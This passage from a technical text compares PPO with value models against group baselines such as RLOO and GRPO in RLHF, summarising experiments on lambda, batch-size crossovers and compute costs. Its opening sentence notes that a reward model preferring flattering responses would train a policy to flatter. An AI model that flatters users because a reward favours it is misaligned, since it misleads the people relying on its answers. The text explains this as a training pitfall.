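A group baseline can't correct errors in the reward differences between responses. If the reward model scores the flattering response higher than the other, RLOO will train the policy to flatter.

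### The case for a single action

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that RLHF practitioners had adopted PPO from robotics and games but didn't need most of its components. They proposed treating the whole response as one action. Since the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, every token then gets the same weight, $R - b$, where $R$ is the reward including the penalties and $b$ is a baseline for the prompt.

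Their first reason is that RLHF starts with a model already trained to answer prompts. Policy gradients got their reputation for being too noisy for problems with tens of thousands of possible actions largely from systems that started with random or weak policies. A trained model gives most tokens a very low probability. In the Llama model that Ahmadian and colleagues examined, after the first token, about 60 per cent of the probability at each step went to a single token and more than 90 per cent to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

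They also point out that the reward model scores only finished responses and that appending a token is deterministic. Nothing in the environment therefore forces a division into steps, and they see no real reward at intermediate tokens for a value model to predict. (The penalties do arrive at intermediate tokens, but they don't consider these meaningful.)

Accepting bias to reduce gradient noise isn't worthwhile if the gradients aren't very noisy to begin with. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue, with a learned reward model and $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 or 1. The reward rose with every increase in $\lambda$. PPO's clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

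They then compared complete methods on summarization and dialogue. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against reference responses from the datasets.

| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B: wins (%) | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B: wins (%) | Dialogue, Llama 7B: wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value model | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping | Value model | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
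| Whole response as one action | Running average of all scores | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses | The other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses | The other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The second and third rows are the most informative. A running average, which is a single number for all prompts, did at least as well as a trained value model when both were used only as baselines. Either a lack of noise to remove or a poor value model could explain this, and the comparison can't show which. RLOO's lead over PPO is larger but harder to interpret, because RLOO also learns from several responses to each prompt.

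PPO's run on dialogue with Llama looks like a failure. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and 61 for RLOO with four responses. The stopping bias described earlier would produce such short responses, because training with $\lambda$ below 1 favours ending a response when the value model underestimates unfinished ones. This explanation is a guess, since Ahmadian and colleagues don't investigate the cause. They acknowledge that they relied on simulated judgements and didn't study reward over-optimization.

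### Long reasoning and agents

These experiments used short responses, and the argument weakens as responses get longer, because small amounts of noise from thousands of tokens can add up to a lot. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* gives a bound for the simplest estimator, which multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by a score between 0 and 1. Given the preceding tokens, the gradient of the next token's log-probability averages to zero, so the gradients for different tokens are uncorrelated and their average squared sizes add up. If none of these averages exceeds $C$, the variance for a response of $H$ tokens is at most $CH$, an upper limit that allows the noise to grow in proportion to length.

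The experiments on long mathematics problems described in earlier sections also conflict with the finding on $\lambda$. Yuan and colleagues' policies scored about 12 points higher with $\lambda = 0.95$ than with $\lambda = 1$, and their repaired PPO beat GRPO on the AIME. Qi and colleagues' BPCO learned faster than a group baseline on open-ended prompts.

The premise that the policy alone determines the next prefix also holds less well for agents, because the output of a command depends on the computer too. Everything the agent writes can still be treated as a single action, but the score then also varies with events that the policy didn't choose. A value model can be given the command's output and adjust its prediction, whereas a group average stays the same. Shen and colleagues list delayed feedback and credit assignment over time among the problems that multi-turn interaction adds. *To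 Critic Or Not To Critic* cites earlier comparisons in which PPO beat GRPO on longer control tasks and with multi-turn agents, but notes that the ranking varied by task.

### More than 1,200 training runs

Most comparisons of the two approaches use a single batch size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, by researchers at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, varied both the batch size and how heavily PPO relied on its value model. Of the more than 1,200 runs, 96 trained language models. PPO and GRPO differed only in how they calculated advantages. Both optimized the same policy-gradient objective, which ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much.

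| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pendulum and HalfCheetah | Problems with a checkable answer | Completing jobs with shell commands |
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens over 64 turns |
| Responses or episodes per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Random seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

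PPO used VAPO's rule, $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha L)$, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. In a long response, these settings give the score direct weights of about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51 at the first token. With a low $\alpha$, PPO therefore depends almost entirely on the value model early in a response. The value models were trained on full returns and received information hidden from the policy. PPO sampled one response per prompt, while GRPO sampled 16 except in the smallest batches.

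The paper explains what to expect in terms of the two quantities introduced earlier: the alignment $c$ of an estimator's average gradient with the true one, and its noise scale $\nu$. The noise scale extends a measure from *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), which found that it predicts the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude on tasks from image recognition to video games. Enlarging the batch averages away the noise but leaves the alignment as it was. If PPO has the lower alignment and a sufficiently lower noise scale, it gives the better direction up to a batch size of

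$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - q\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{q - 1}, \qquad q = \left(\frac{c_{\text{GRPO}}}{c_{\text{PPO}}}\right)^2,$$

and GRPO gives the better one beyond it.

Suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000. If PPO relies heavily on the value model and has an alignment of 0.7 and a noise scale of 1,000, GRPO overtakes PPO at about 1,900 responses per update. If PPO relies less on the value model and has an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 2,000, GRPO overtakes PPO at about 16,500. Doubling both methods' noise scales doubles the number of responses GRPO needs to overtake PPO, so GRPO should need more responses per update on tasks with noisier gradients.

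In the control tasks, where the researchers could measure gradients accurately, the similarity formula fitted well. They estimated $c$ and $\nu$ from batches of 65,536 episodes and predicted the similarity at smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. As episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 on Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah.

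The next table gives the batch size from which GRPO kept a lead over PPO, or from which PPO no longer had a lead. A lead is a difference of more than two standard errors.

| Task | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
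| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead from 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
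| Terminal | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

Longer episodes and lighter use of the value model mostly delayed GRPO. In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. At that setting, therefore, nearly all the benefit came from using the value model as a baseline, and bootstrapping added almost nothing.

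The average test scores of the language models, in per cent, show how large the differences were:

| Task and responses per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
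| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | — | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | — | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | — | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, a value model raised scores by less than three points at the smallest batch size and not at all at the largest, and relying on it heavily did lasting harm. For terminal agents, it raised scores by up to six points at 512 responses per update. VAPO used this batch size, which is common in practice, so its success does not show what would happen with much larger batches.

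The terminal results need the most caution because they come from one training run per setting. Their standard errors cover only repeated evaluation of the finished model, and a second training run could differ by more than those errors. The two kinds of task also differ in much more than length, so the later crossover for agents can't be attributed to length alone. The researchers measured the trade-off between alignment and noise only in the control tasks, so extending it to language models is an inference from similar training results.

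PPO's lead in small batches may come partly from training on more tasks per update. With 128 responses per update, PPO trained on 128 different terminal tasks, while GRPO trained on eight, with 16 responses to each. Smaller groups might not have helped GRPO, since in mathematics groups of 16 gave gradient directions close to the best of any group size tested. But learning from one response per prompt is a benefit of having a value model, so it is fair to count the greater variety of tasks in PPO's favor.

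The value models were given hidden information: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. This could have made PPO look better than it would be in ordinary use, though in mathematics it apparently didn't. Policies trained with and without the hidden information scored within 0.3 points of each other on the test average, even though the value model with the answer explained 97 per cent of the variance in returns at the last token and the one without it explained 53 per cent. The paper reports no such check for terminal agents, where the tests contain much more information than the agent can see.

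All these rewards came from rules or from the simulators. Ahmadian and colleagues' results are still more relevant to short chat responses scored by a learned reward model, and they support using a group baseline.

### What each approach costs

With a learned reward model and a reference model, PPO keeps four networks in memory and RLOO keeps three. *Aligning to What?* gives the saving as two networks, but it lists the same three for RLOO. When a rule supplies the score and there is no KL penalty, PPO needs two networks and GRPO needs one. The value model also uses more memory than a frozen network of the same size. Many projects train it in advance, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal agents.

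| | Value model | Group baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Extra network to store and train | Yes | No |
| Responses needed per prompt | One | At least two, often 16 |
| Different prompts in a batch of 512 responses | Up to 512 | 32 with groups of 16 |
| When a response's advantage is available | When that response is finished | When the whole group is finished |

The last row matters for reasoning models and agents, whose responses vary greatly in length. Lambert notes that a single slow response can leave most of the hardware idle until it finishes. PPO and GRPO both have this problem if the program waits for a full batch before each update. Many systems instead train on the most recently finished responses. PPO can then use each response as it arrives, but GRPO with groups of 16 has to hold 15 finished responses until the last one is done. If one response in 20 is very slow, 56 per cent of these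 groups will contain at least one. By the time such a group is complete, the policy may differ from the version that generated it.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* estimated computation in GPU-hours. For terminal agents, PPO with 128 responses per update scored 33.8 per cent after 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 512 responses per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9 per cent. The estimate excludes 50 GPU-hours of value pretraining, but even with those added, PPO used well under half as much computation as GRPO. At 2,048 responses per update, GRPO instead matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less computation. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 responses per update had the highest average score of any run and used less computation than every run with a larger batch.

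These estimates exclude idle time, including GRPO's extra waiting. They also exclude time on the processors that run the agents' commands, which grows with the number of responses. Generation accounted for about 80 per cent of GRPO's GPU-hours on the terminal tasks. When generation takes that much compute, a value model that gets more out of each response can save more compute than its training uses, at least until the batch is large enough for averaging to provide the same benefit.

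Some methods combine a value model with comparisons between responses. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* describes two, EVPO and SPPO. EVPO uses explained variance to choose between a learned baseline and a sampled one. SPPO trains a value model to predict one baseline for the whole response, so it needs only one response per prompt. *Le Critique* proposes a baseline that shifts between the value model and the group average, mainly to protect against a poorly trained value model.
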